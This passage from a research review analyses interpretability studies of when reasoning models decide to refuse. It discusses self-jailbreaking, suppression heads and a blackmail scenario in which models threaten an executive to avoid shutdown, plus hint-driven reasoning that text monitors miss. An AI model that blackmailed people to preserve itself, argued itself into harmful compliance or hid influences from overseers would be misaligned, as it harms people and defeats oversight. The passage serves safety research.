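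They then trained a linear probe on the model's last-layer activation at the first token of the trace. To limit overfitting, they reduced each activation to its 100 main directions of variation and tested the probe only on prompts left out of its training. AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95 for harmful and benign prompts separately, and between 0.90 and 0.97 for all prompts together. A control probe given only the identity of the first token scored close to 0.5, except for gpt-oss-20b, where it scored 0.60.

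This control shows that the information does not come from the first token. The activation at that position depends only on that token and the prompt, so nearly all the predictive information must come from the prompt. Probes at earlier positions support this, since they did poorly through most of the user's request and much better near its end. Ri and colleagues interpret the rise as the decision consolidating late, but it may also have a simpler cause, which is that a model halfway through a request has not yet processed the rest of it.

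They also measured how far apart the activations of eventual refusals and eventual compliances lie at each relative position in the trace:

J = |μ_R − μ_C|² / (total variance within the two groups)

Here μ_R and μ_C are the average activations of the two groups. J was high at the first token, fell through the middle of the trace and rose again at the end. All nine models tested showed this pattern, including the distilled Llama model, whose outcomes can depend heavily on the opening sentence.

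The dip doesn't necessarily mean that the model reopens the question. Most traces start with much the same word, but halfway through, one trace may be at "privacy" and another at "therefore". Such differences increase the variance within each group and so lower J, even if the distance between the averages stays the same. The rise at the end is less surprising, because by then many traces have stated what the model will do. (Yin and colleagues found that a different refusal score drops sharply there in some poorly aligned models.)

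### A prompt's refusal rate and a single run

An activation at the end of the prompt is the same for every run from that prompt, so it can carry information about how often the model refuses the prompt, but not about which runs will end in refusal. The first token of the trace adds very little information because it is nearly always the same word.

A probe can get a high AUROC by predicting only how often the model refuses each prompt. Suppose a model always refuses 25 of 100 prompts, always answers another 25, and refuses each of the other 50 half the time. The probe gives each prompt its correct refusal rate as a score. The model then runs once on each prompt and refuses 25 of the 50 mixed ones. Of the 50 refusals, 25 have a score of 1 and 25 have a score of 0.5. Of the 50 compliant answers, 25 have a score of 0.5 and 25 have a score of 0. If each refusal is paired with each compliant answer,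 the refusal has the higher score in three quarters of the pairs. The rest are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875.

That is within the range that Ri and colleagues report, although in this example nothing has settled the outcome for half of the prompts. If m is the share of evenly split prompts and the others divide equally between certain refusal and certain compliance, then

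AUROC = 1 − m²/2

A probe can reach an AUROC of 0.95 when the model is equally likely to refuse or comply on almost a third of prompts, and 0.84 when this is true of more than half. Real refusal rates vary more than this, and a real probe makes errors even on clear prompts, so the true share of prompts where the choice is still open could be much smaller. The AUROC alone isn't enough to determine that share.

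To test whether a probe can tell individual runs apart, researchers would have to sample many runs from each prompt and check how often the probe ranks a refusal above a compliant answer to the same prompt. At the end of the prompt, the result would have to be 0.5, the chance level, because the runs are still identical. A probe could do better only after sampling has made them different. Ri and colleagues used only one run per prompt for their probe, so their data mix differences between prompts with differences between runs.

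It is also unclear whether the probe detects a decision in progress or only how harmful the request seems. Training separate probes on harmful and benign prompts prevents a probe from succeeding just by telling the two groups apart, but prompts within each group still differ a great deal. For example, gpt-oss-20b wrongly refused 58% of the prompts from one benign benchmark (OR-Bench), 43% from another (FalseReject) and 3% from a third (CoCoNot). Ranking the prompts from these three by benchmark alone would predict refusal with an AUROC of about 0.67.

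A fair baseline for the probe would be a classifier trained on the text of the prompt, perhaps using another model's representation. Ri and colleagues report no such baseline in the paper or its appendices. If one scored 0.90, the probe's 0.94 for gpt-oss-20b on all prompts together would be weak evidence about that model's internal decision. Yamaguchi and colleagues made all four of their models comply more by removing an internal signal, so some such signal contributes to refusal, but the first-token probe may be detecting something else.

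### How much the prompt settles and how much the trace does

The variation in outcomes across a set of prompts can be divided into three parts. Let q̄ be the overall refusal rate, q₀ the probability of refusal at the end of a given prompt, and q_T the probability at the end of a given trace. Then

q̄(1 − q̄) = Var(q₀) + E[(q_T − q₀)²] + E[q_T(1 − q_T)]

Var(q₀) measures how much refusal rates differ between prompts, so it is the part of the variance that the prompt settles. The middle term is the part that the trace settles, and the last term is the part that remains unsettled until the response. A probe at the end of the prompt can explain at most Var(q₀). The two-stage sampling of Yamaguchi and colleagues compares only the other two terms.

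Their averages allow a rough estimate if we treat the scores as yes-or-no outcomes. For gpt-oss-20b, the total variance is 0.228 × 0.772 = 0.176. A standard deviation s between 0 and 0.5 corresponds to a variance of at most s/2, so the average variance among runs from the same prompt is at most 0.045/2, about 0.023. The prompt therefore accounts for at least 87% of the variation. The same calculation gives at least 79% for Qwen3-8B and 50 to 55% for the DeepSeek distillations. These minimums are slightly too high because using only five traces per prompt underestimates how much the traces vary.

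The two studies' findings on gpt-oss-20b are therefore consistent. Over a broad set of prompts, the prompt accounts for most of the variation in whether the model refuses, and a probe can predict much of it. On the few prompts that could go either way, the trace accounts for nearly all of the variation, and the decision often forms over many sentences. How much the prompt and the trace each account for depends on which prompts are tested. Ri and colleagues used harder ones, on which gpt-oss-20b complied with 26.5% of the harmful requests and refused 44.9% of the benign ones, and more of these prompts may have been able to go either way.

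### What happens after the first fifth of the trace

Ri and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the outcome rarely changes after roughly the first 20% of the trace. To test this, they sampled eight traces per prompt, cut each at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of its length, and generated eight final responses from each prefix. They then measured continuation variance, the average of 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals among the eight responses. The maximum is 1, and prefixes with even odds of refusal would give 0.875 on average. Continuation variance was below 0.2 at the 20% cut in all four models and fell further at later cuts.

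A value of 0.2 could mean that almost every prefix leans about 95 to 5, or that nearly a quarter of prefixes are still split about 50 to 50 while the rest are settled. The starting value also matters. On the prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues used, the same bound on the variance implies that, before writing any trace, gpt-oss-20b would score no more than about 0.09 and Qwen3-8B no more than about 0.21. A low value 20% of the way through the trace may therefore reflect easy prompts more than the reasoning up to that point.

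Another limit is that the researchers appear to have made the model answer immediately after each cut, which is closer to forced answering than to resampling. The test shows that the model's immediate answer is consistent, but further reasoning could still change that answer. The measure also doesn't compare one cut with the next. If all eight forced answers complied at the first cut and all eight refused at the end, the continuation variance would be zero at both points, even though the outcome had reversed.

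Comparing responses with and without thinking gives more direct evidence about when the choice to refuse is settled. Ri and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times with a reasoning trace and 32 times without one, and took the majority outcome in each condition. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70 to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. It changed for up to 30%, which is a large share if many of the prompts were too clear for reasoning to make a difference. Comparing majorities also misses some changes, since a prompt whose refusal rate falls from 95% to 55% still counts as unchanged.

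With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and benign requests, while gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more of both, so no model improved on both kinds of prompt. A more sensitive measure that counted any change in the refusal rate gave broadly similar results, with Phi-4-Reasoning as a mild exception. Making the models continue past their normal stopping point had little further effect.

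An anonymous conference submission, *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), compared reasoning models with matched ordinary chat models, covering 18 models in five families. Reasoning improved the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering benign ones in only one family, that of DeepSeek R1.

Reasoning could still change outcomes despite both results. If the trace leads the model to refuse a harmful request and a harmless one, both of which it would otherwise have complied with, it has changed two outcomes without improving the model's judgement. Agreement between the two modes also doesn't show that the decision came before the trace, since the model may decide separately in each mode.

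### When the text changes its mind

Many traces appear to switch between refusing and complying. A model may write that a request is dangerous, then that the user is probably a researcher, then that it should decline after all. Ri and colleagues examined whether these changes affect the outcome. They sampled four traces for each of 500 prompts and had three commercial models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. All three agreed on 64% of the sentences, so the labels are usable but noisy. Depending on the model, 15 to 34% of traces contained at least one change of stance.

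For each change, they cut the trace after the last sentence with the old stance and again after the last sentence with the new one, and generated 100 final responses from each prefix. Here the outcome counted as "locked" if at most 5% or at least 95% of the responses from the earlier prefix were refusals. Between 73 and 77% of stance changes happened while the outcome was locked, and 71 to 92% produced no statistically significant shift in the refusal rate. Of the significant shifts, 87 to 98% were in the direction of the new stance.

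A passage where a model's reasoning seems to turn toward or away from refusal therefore usually has little immediate effect. But the test misses moderate effects. With 100 responses on each side, a rise from 50 refusals to 60 would not reach the usual 5% significance level. The test also measures only the immediate answer, so it could miss a passage of doubt that leaves that answer unchanged but starts a line of thought that changes the outcome later.

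The 75% of stance changes that occur while the outcome is locked also needs to be compared with the share of all sentences in these traces that occur while it is locked, which Ri and colleagues do not report. If that share is 90%, stance changes are more frequent while the outcome is open, but if it is 50%, they are more frequent while the outcome is locked.

Qwen3-8B averaged 1.20 stance changes per trace and 0.10 changes with a significant effect, while gpt-oss-20b averaged 0.32 and 0.09. gpt-oss-20b changed stance much less often, but more than a quarter of its changes had a significant effect, compared with about one in twelve for Qwen3-8B. This agrees with the more gradual development that Yamaguchi and colleagues saw in gpt-oss-20b, although they selected their prompts quite differently.

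### Inserting a change of stance

Researchers can also write a change of stance into the trace themselves. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-4B in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, using playlist requests to a music assistant. Around the middle of a trace, they inserted a fluent but mistaken step, such as a claim that a harmless request breaks the rules, and let the model write the rest. They called the case hard if the final decision changed and easy if it did not.

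A method called Concept Walk tracks the effect inside the model. The safety direction is the difference between the average activations for paired unsafe and safe prompts. Concept Walk averages the activations over all the tokens in each reasoning step, then compares this average with the safety direction using cosine similarity. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Plotting it for each step shows how strongly the model's activations resemble those for unsafe prompts.

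The inserted step shifted this value for many steps in the hard cases, but only briefly in the easy ones, where the value then returned to its earlier course. After the inserted claim, the model refused one request for classic rock songs. When asked for a bar-crawl playlist, it considered the claim, decided that a playlist was an ordinary request and carried on. Li and colleagues conclude that the model relies on its reasoning in hard cases, but that in easy cases the reasoning has little effect on its decision.

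The contrast between hard and easy cases comes partly from how they are defined. A case counts as hard because the final decision changed, and a trace that leads to a different decision will usually contain different text. After the inserted step, the classic rock trace discusses why the model must not answer, so its activations unsurprisingly move towards those of unsafe requests. The easy cases also don't show that the trace had no effect on the decision. In the bar-crawl example, the model wrote out a reason for rejecting the false claim, which may have preserved the outcome.

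The data also limit what the experiment can establish. Another language model, Mistral-7B, wrote all the prompts in two categories, hate and harm. Li and colleagues kept only the prompts that Qwen3-4B already classified correctly. This left 752 harmless and 437 violating requests, and probably removed many close calls. They warn that few violating requests remained after they split these into hard and easy, so their main results come from harmless requests that the model came to treat as forbidden mid-trace. They also computed the safety direction with thinking turned off, so it may fit activations from a trace less well.

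In these datasets, inserting a sentence in the middle of a trace reverses a small model's decision on some requests but not on others. The datasets can't show how common either result is in ordinary use, or when the decision would have become fixed without the inserted sentence. Finding that point would take repeated continuations from the original traces. The described procedure suggests that each case received only one new continuation. If so, some of the hard cases may be requests on which the model's decision would have varied even without the insertion.

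## Reversals at the end of thinking

A trace can discuss the dangers of a request at length and still lead to a harmful answer. Yin and colleagues propose that in poorly aligned reasoning models the intention to refuse lasts until the trace is over, then collapses in the last few tokens before the response, a drop they call the refusal cliff. If they are right, a monitor that read only the trace would miss the change. But their measurements may instead show models that recognised the harm throughout and were already going to comply.

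### The refusal score

Yin and colleagues trained a linear probe on last-layer activations at the final token of the closing template (the closing marker and the fixed tokens around it), where the model produces the first word of its response. The positive examples were harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard benchmark, that the model had refused. A response counted as a refusal if its first 32 tokens contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The negative examples were harmless requests with compliant answers from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The researchers used 256 examples, and the probe classified over 95% of held-out examples correctly.

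They then applied the probe to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace and called its output the refusal score. In poorly aligned models, such as the DeepSeek distillations, the score rose gradually, stayed high for most of the trace and fell abruptly at the template tokens. In better-aligned models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, the score barely fell at those tokens and sometimes rose.

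During the high stretch, the poorly aligned models scored about as high as well-aligned models from the same families. The final drop was larger in deeper layers. When the researchers cut the trace short and inserted the closing marker, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

### Switching off attention heads

An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The distilled Llama model has 1,024 of them. Because the template tokens are always the same, Yin and colleagues reasoned that the drop must depend on what the heads retrieve from earlier text. To find the heads responsible, they took what each head adds to the residual stream at the end of the template and fed it to the probe by itself:

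s = w · Δh + b

Here Δh is the head's contribution when all other heads in its layer are set to zero, and w and b are the probe's weights and constant. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the score. The paper calls them refusal suppression heads.

This calculation selects heads by their effect on the probe, so it cannot check what the probe measures. The model's behavior without those heads is better evidence. With about 3% of heads switched off, which would be 31 in the distilled Llama model, the share of harmful responses fell below 10%. The unmodified Llama and Qwen distillations had responded harmfully to 32% and 31% of JailbreakBench requests, and to 19% and 38% of WildJailbreak requests, some of which are disguised to get past safety training.

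These heads seem to contribute to harmful compliance, but perhaps not at the end of the trace. The paper's formula scales a head's output at every token, so switching the head off can also change the trace itself. The paper does not report comparing these heads with randomly chosen ones or testing whether the altered models refused more harmless requests. A model that refused everything or wrote nonsense would also give few harmful responses. Yin and colleagues removed at most 3% of heads when they generated responses, because removing many can make the text incoherent.

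### Training on the largest drops

Yin and colleagues also used the drop to choose training data. For each example, they computed I − I′, where I is the refusal score in the high stretch and I′ is the score at the end. They then fine-tuned the models on the examples with the largest difference. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after training on different selections from the same dataset.

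| Training examples | Number | Llama, JailbreakBench | Qwen, JailbreakBench | Llama, WildJailbreak | Qwen, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| Full dataset | about 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Chosen by keywords | 21,566 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Chosen by a language model | 5,616 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Largest drops | 700 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

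The share of data used is 1.7% in the abstract but 1.3% in the introduction. The abstract's figure is about right, since 700 out of 40,000 examples is 1.75%. According to the introduction, harmful responses fell below 5%, but the results range from 3% to 6%.

Training on 700 examples clearly helps, but the comparison doesn't include 700 examples chosen at random, which might have done just as well. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) reports refusal rates above 95% after retraining a different model, s1.1-7B, with as few as 50 randomly selected safety examples added to its reasoning data. Those examples contained careful reasoning about safety policies, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the success of a small training set is only weak evidence that the size of the drop identifies the most useful examples.

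### What the probe could be measuring

In the probe's training data, every refused request was harmful and every answered request was harmless. A probe that detected only harm would therefore be as accurate on that data as one that detected only refusal. The actual probe may well combine the two. Suppose it adds 3 for harm and 3 for refusal, with a constant of −3. A refused harmful request then scores σ(3) = 0.95, an answered harmless request scores σ(−3) = 0.05, and an answered harmful request scores σ(0) = 0.5. If the score falls from 0.95 to 0.5 during a run, either the refusal signal or the harm signal could have disappeared.

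The researchers also trained the probe at one position and applied it at hundreds of others. The last layer prepares the model's next word. At the end of the template, that is the first word of the response, so an activation there could well reveal that an apology is coming. In the middle of a trace, it is just the next word of the trace, so a high score may mean only that the text is about crime or danger. The low score at the end is therefore easier to interpret than the high scores before it.

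Even the low score is an imperfect measure of compliance. When Yang and colleagues checked 50 responses by hand in their study of the distilled Llama model, they found that phrase matching caught only 36% of refusals. Because Yin and colleagues selected their refusals by such phrases, their probe may give low scores to refusals that are worded differently. It may have done so on JailbreakBench, where switching off heads more than doubled the final score in at least some models. The score in those models must have started below 0.5, yet the two distilled models gave harmless responses to about two thirds of requests. If their scores were among those that more than doubled, either the probe missed many refusals or many of the harmless responses were not refusals. Yin and colleagues group their curves by model, not outcome, so the curves don't show whether the drop is confined to traces that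 end in compliance.

### Recognising harm without refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that models answer and harmless requests that they refuse, the two kinds of example missing from the probe's training data. They used three chat models that write no reasoning trace. At each of two positions, they computed the average activation for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones, then checked which average the missing cases were closer to.

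At the last token of the user's request, the model's activations for harmful requests it would answer resembled those for harmful requests it would refuse. At the last template token before the response, they resembled those for harmless requests it would answer. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. The activations therefore mainly reflected whether the request was harmful at the first position and whether the model would refuse it at the second.

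This closely resembles the refusal cliff, although these models have no trace in which to form and then abandon an intention to refuse. The match isn't exact, because Zhao and colleagues computed new averages at each position instead of applying one probe throughout the text. If the same separation holds at the end of a trace, a probe that responds to both harm and refusal should score any harmful request high during the trace, then drop at the template if the model is about to comply and stay high if it is about to refuse. Yin and colleagues found this difference between poorly and well-aligned models.

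Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the two signals have different effects. They added a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. For harmless requests, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harm direction to the activations changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Without the extra question, adding either direction could make the model refuse. Harm and refusal are therefore distinct but connected. Reblitz-Richardson likewise found that refusal in an OLMo model draws on a narrow harm signal.

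Several later papers support the distinction by looking at layers or at training. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) distinguished harmful from harmless prompts using the activations of base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. *SafeDepth* (2026), which studies models that can skip some of their layers, detected harmful intent at layer 16 with an AUROC of 0.946, but whether the model refused could still depend on whether it ran a later layer. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that in a multilingual model the direction separating harmful from harmless requests was nearly perpendicular to the change that accompanied refusal. The harm signal peaked in the middle layers, while the size of the refusal-related change grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18.

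These layer results partly support Yin and colleagues. If refusal is the larger signal in late layers, a last-layer probe trained just before the response probably does measure refusal at that position. *HARC* (2026) also found that the harm and refusal directions differ most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. These findings don't establish what the same probe measures in the middle of a trace.

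Reasoning training may weaken refusal while leaving the recognition of harm intact. Yong and Bach tested reasoning models whose original chat versions gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT prompts. After reasoning training, the rates rose to between 60% and 95%. When asked directly, three of the reasoning models still classified 95 to 99% of the prompts as unsafe. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned chat models on up to 400 examples of harmful compliance. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but their internal harm signal hardly changed. The refusal signal also changed little, so these two signals don't fully determine what a model does.

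### Changes during the trace

Yong and Bach suggest that the outcome changes earlier, while the model is still writing its trace. They found that models often invent an innocent reason for a harmful request, such as assuming the user is a security professional testing defences. They call this self-jailbreaking. Such sentences appeared in the traces of roughly 20 to 60% of harmful responses, depending on the model, so self-jailbreaking explains only some of the failures.

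To see what these sentences do inside s1.1-7B, Yong and Bach measured compliance and perceived harm along separate directions. They found the compliance direction using system prompts that made the original chat model comply or refuse, and the harm direction using prompts that made it call requests safe or unsafe. In 102 hand-labelled cases, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised compliance by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harm by 2.9. When they regenerated the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, the average changes were only −0.2 for compliance and 0.1 for perceived harm.

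Part of this difference may reflect the sentences' topic, since a sentence about an innocent user will produce activations associated with innocence. But Yong and Bach also added the perceived-harm direction after such sentences and found that the model refused more often, so the harm signal can affect the answer. Their results are hard to reconcile with a refusal score that stays high until the template. Yin and colleagues' curves are averages and may hide the changes, or their probe may not detect them. The two studies also measured activations in different models.

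### Why the outcome cannot reverse at a fixed token

The outcome probability q is the average of its possible next values, so it cannot change when the next token is certain. Once the model has begun the closing template, the remaining tokens are almost certain, so the probability of refusal cannot fall sharply across them, even if the refusal score does.

The one real choice is whether to stop reasoning. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of closing the trace now, and that it refuses 5% of the time if it does. Even if it would always refuse after further reasoning, the probability of refusal just before this choice is

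0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145

Compliance was therefore already likely. A large reversal at the marker would require the model to have stopped reasoning where it would usually have continued.

The results from the shortened traces support the same conclusion. These traces ended with the same template as the full ones, but the drop was smaller and the models refused more often. So the additional reasoning in the full traces must have moved the models towards compliance before the template. Yong and Bach give a similar explanation for an earlier finding that reasoning models become safer when they have to skip their trace. They suggest that without a trace, the models can't reason their way into complying.

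The model's internal state could still change at the template. The attention heads could bring in information from the trace that favors complying and override a signal that would otherwise lead to refusal. Switching off those heads there might then restore refusal, even though the unmodified model was almost certain to comply from the last sentence of the trace onward.

### Predicting a late drop early

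A late drop in the refusal score is compatible with Ri and colleagues' finding that a first-token probe can predict the outcome early. Suppose that halfway through the trace, the refusal score is between 0.93 and 0.97 in traces that will end in refusal, and between 0.86 and 0.90 in those that will end in compliance. All of these scores suggest a firm intention to refuse, yet a threshold of 0.915 predicts every outcome correctly. A probe trained on outcomes could use a difference like this, or one that the refusal score does not capture, to predict the drop long before it happens.

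Yin and colleagues found that the score falls at the end of the trace, while Ri and colleagues found that the separation between refusals and compliances grows there. Both results could reflect the same event, though they seem to conflict. If the score falls in traces that lead to compliance and stays high in those that lead to refusal, the average falls while the gap between the groups widens.

### An experiment that could separate the two readings

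Researchers could run a three-part experiment to find out whether the drop is a late change of decision or only a change in what the probe measures.

1. They would collect all four combinations of harmful or harmless request and refusal or compliance, with outcomes labelled by people or a good classifier instead of by key phrases. Where possible, both outcomes should come from the same prompt. The 32 prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected for the distilled Llama model would be a good start, because some of its traces lead to refusal and others to compliance. At each position, the researchers would train one probe for harm and another for refusal, balancing each training set so that neither label predicts the other.
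2. They would resample many continuations from several points in the high stretch and from each of the last few sentences, to find out when the probability of refusal fell.
3. They would keep the trace fixed and switch off the suppression heads only at the template tokens. The same test with random heads, and with harmless requests, would show whether the effect is specific to these heads and to harmful requests.

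If the probability of refusal is already low during the high stretch, and only the harm probe reads high there, the cliff reflects a change in what the original probe measures. If the probability stays high until the last few sentences and then falls, the model does reverse late, but while still writing the trace, where a monitor could look for the change. The results would match Yin and colleagues' account most closely if a refusal probe stayed high up to the closing marker even when nearly all continuations complied, and switching off the heads at the template alone restored refusal. That would mean that the model still carried a signal towards refusal at the end of its trace, and that these heads normally stopped it from affecting the response.

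## Harmful actions and hidden influences

When an agent does harm that nobody requested, its trace may be the only written record of the decision. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled traces in which models chose blackmail, and traces in which a hint changed the model's answer but was never mentioned. Planning sentences influenced the decision to blackmail more than the model's stated wish to survive. The hint changed the answer through many small shifts, and no single sentence revealed its influence.

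### How a model decides to blackmail

The scenario comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of "agentic misalignment". The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles email for a consulting firm. At 4:53 p.m., the inbox shows that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. Other emails reveal that Johnson is having an affair. The user asks only for replies to urgent messages, but the prompt also instructs the model to consider how its situation affects its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

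Macar and colleagues used four open-weight models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, a large Llama model modified by Nvidia, and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations from every sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan or expressing a wish to survive.

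They measured a sentence's importance by comparing two sets of continuations. Let Q be the distribution of responses when the sentence stays, and P the distribution when the model writes something different in its place. Then

importance = D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes a. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. If 80% of continuations end in blackmail with the sentence and 60% without it, the importance is 0.105. The measure has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a sentence made blackmail more or less likely.

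This measure can mislead because the model may restate an idea after losing it. Suppose the researchers remove the sentence in which the model notices that the affair gives it leverage. The emails are still in the prompt, so the model may notice the same thing three sentences later. If blackmail follows 90% of the time with the idea and 10% of the time without it, but the model restates the idea in 95% of continuations, then the blackmail rate after removal is

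0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

The importance is only 0.008, although the idea accounts for nearly all of the difference. When Macar and colleagues used the simple measure, they got about the same importance for every type of sentence.

They therefore also measured resilience, the number of resamplings needed to keep an idea out of the trace. They resampled from the sentence's position and searched the new text for the closest match to the original. If the match was close enough, they resampled again from there, repeating this until no close match remained. A stricter measure of importance uses only continuations in which the idea never returns. In the example above, this would mean comparing 90% with 10%, which gives 1.76.

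By the stricter measure, self-preservation sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" had almost no effect. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to changing a 50% chance of blackmail by 2 to 4 percentage points. They were also the easiest to remove, usually disappearing after one to four rounds. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to email Johnson and threaten to expose the affair, were more important. Macar and colleagues conclude that the models' talk of survival is closer to a rationalisation than a cause.

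The result for planning sentences partly follows from the method. The stricter measure keeps only continuations that contain nothing like the removed plan, and a model that never again writes about threatening Johnson will rarely threaten him. The low score for self-preservation is more informative, because a model can easily blackmail someone without mentioning its own survival. The labelling rules also counted plans that stressed survival as self-preservation, which should have raised that category's score.

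But when a sentence about survival is removed, the emails about the shutdown and the instruction to consider the model's goals stay in the prompt, where they can affect every later token. The experiment therefore tests whether stating the motive matters, and an unstated motive could still influence what the model does. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and say that it doesn't settle whether self-preservation occurs in current models. It does mean that a text monitor that flags talk of survival would be responding to sentences with little effect on the outcome.

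### Adding second thoughts

Macar and colleagues also tried to prevent blackmail by adding sentences at a chosen point in the trace. Each sentence introduced a doubt, an ethical concern, a possible consequence, an alternative, an instruction to pause or a question about the plan. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model's traces or from the same model's traces in a different context. For comparison, the researchers sampled candidate next sentences from the model at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning.

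The first three kinds changed the blackmail rate very little on average. Sentences sampled at the point of insertion had much larger effects, and some types eliminated blackmail. The same pattern appeared in a second scenario, where the model could report someone's misconduct, and when the researchers chose the insertion points at random. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect with any method.

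The difference in effect between handwritten and sampled sentences must come from their wording and how well they fit the context, since identical sentences would have the same effect whatever their origin. A general "Actually, I'm not sure about this" is easy for the model to ignore, while a sampled "However, that's speculative" is a response to the specific plan the model has just written. Also, doubts can be sampled only where the model has some tendency to doubt, and the outcome may still be open at those points.

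The immediate reactions differed less than the final outcomes. A language model classified whether the text just after each insertion ignored it, acknowledged it or changed the plan. In the blackmail scenario, 67% of sampled sentences changed the plan, compared with 62 to 65% of the others. On mathematics problems, handwritten sentences changed the plan more often than sampled ones (65% compared with 55%). The advantage of sampled sentences may therefore be specific to decisions like blackmail. In such cases, experiments that insert a sentence the model didn't generate could underestimate how much the model's own reconsideration would change.

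### A scenario that no longer produces harm

The original blackmail study reported rates of up to 96%. *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) repeated its blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario with four newer commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It used an ordinary step-by-step prompt and one that makes the model consider everyone affected before acting. None of the 48 runs produced a harmful action.

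The sample was small, with three runs for each combination of model, scenario and prompt. Each model therefore had six chances to commit blackmail, and six harmless runs are compatible with a true blackmail rate as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. All 12 runs of the blackmail scenario with the longer prompt also ended before the model stated a final choice. Cooper and Velásquez report that the models rejected blackmail in their reasoning in these runs, but a model that argues against an action halfway through its reasoning may still take it.

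They suggest that developers' training now covers the scenario because it has been public for so long. The models might also recognise it as a test. Either way, resampling is of little use on a model that never blackmails. If q, here the probability of blackmail, is close to zero at the end of the prompt, no sentence in an ordinary trace can be expected to change it much. A harmless result from a new model is also weak evidence of how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. The scenario remains useful for studying how the older open-weight models reach a harmful decision, but studying such decisions in newer models will require less familiar scenarios.

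### An influence the trace never mentions

In the blackmail traces, the model writes its plan openly. Macar and colleagues also studied an influence that the trace doesn't mention. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions, with 100 runs that included a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong, and 100 runs without the hint. They then selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of runs choosing the wrong answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

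They then copied the trace into a prompt without the hint, first only its opening sentence, then its first two sentences, and so on. The model completed the trace and answered 100 times from each prefix. Because the hint was gone, it could affect the answer only through the sentences it had already influenced.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the transplanted part grew, with no large jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly changes which facts the model recalls, how it presents them and whether it goes back to check. They contrast it with a model that settles on the hinted answer first and then justifies it. Across all the traces, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint.

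Every selected trace ended in the hinted answer, so the curve had to rise toward 100% once the text had nearly stated that answer. Unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answer would also show a rise, and Macar and colleagues don't compare the two. The experiment therefore shows the shape of the curve better than it shows how much of the rise the hint caused. The drop in "Wait" is better evidence that the hint altered the reasoning, since it doesn't depend on the 40 selected traces.

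This gradual change seems to conflict with *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, which found that confidence in an answer usually jumps at one sentence. But that study used forced answering, and confidence measured this way can jump when the model reaches a result it was already almost certain to reach. The questions also differ, because a mathematics problem often has one decisive step, whereas an answer chosen by weighing several considerations can shift a little with each.

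A detector that looks for a single revealing sentence would miss a decision of this kind. Suppose that 40 sentences, none of which mentions the hint, each raise the chance of the hinted answer by two percentage points, from 10% to 90% in total. An alarm that requires a 30-point jump would never go off, and a monitor that searches for mentions of the hint would also miss the decision. To catch it, a detector would have to add up weak evidence over the whole trace.

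Even then, one trace may contain too little evidence. If unhinted traces average ten instances of "Wait" and hinted ones average seven, the difference would be clear over a few hundred traces, but ordinary variation would hide it in a single one. Transplanting the trace into a clean prompt is a more sensitive test, but the researcher has to know which part of the prompt to remove.

Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern in hiring decisions. Qwen3-8B read résumés for an IT job and decided whether to interview each candidate. The researchers changed only the name on each résumé, to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. They then grouped similar sentences from thousands of traces and measured how much each group changed the chance of an interview. In the examples they list, no group changed it by more than 7.5 percentage points. Remarks that a candidate was too senior often lowered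 the chance, while a reminder that the decision was only about an interview raised it. Differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in interview decisions between candidates with names suggesting a Black woman and a white man. That figure is a statistical estimate, and the mediation was significant for only five of the eight résumés.

### When deception is settled

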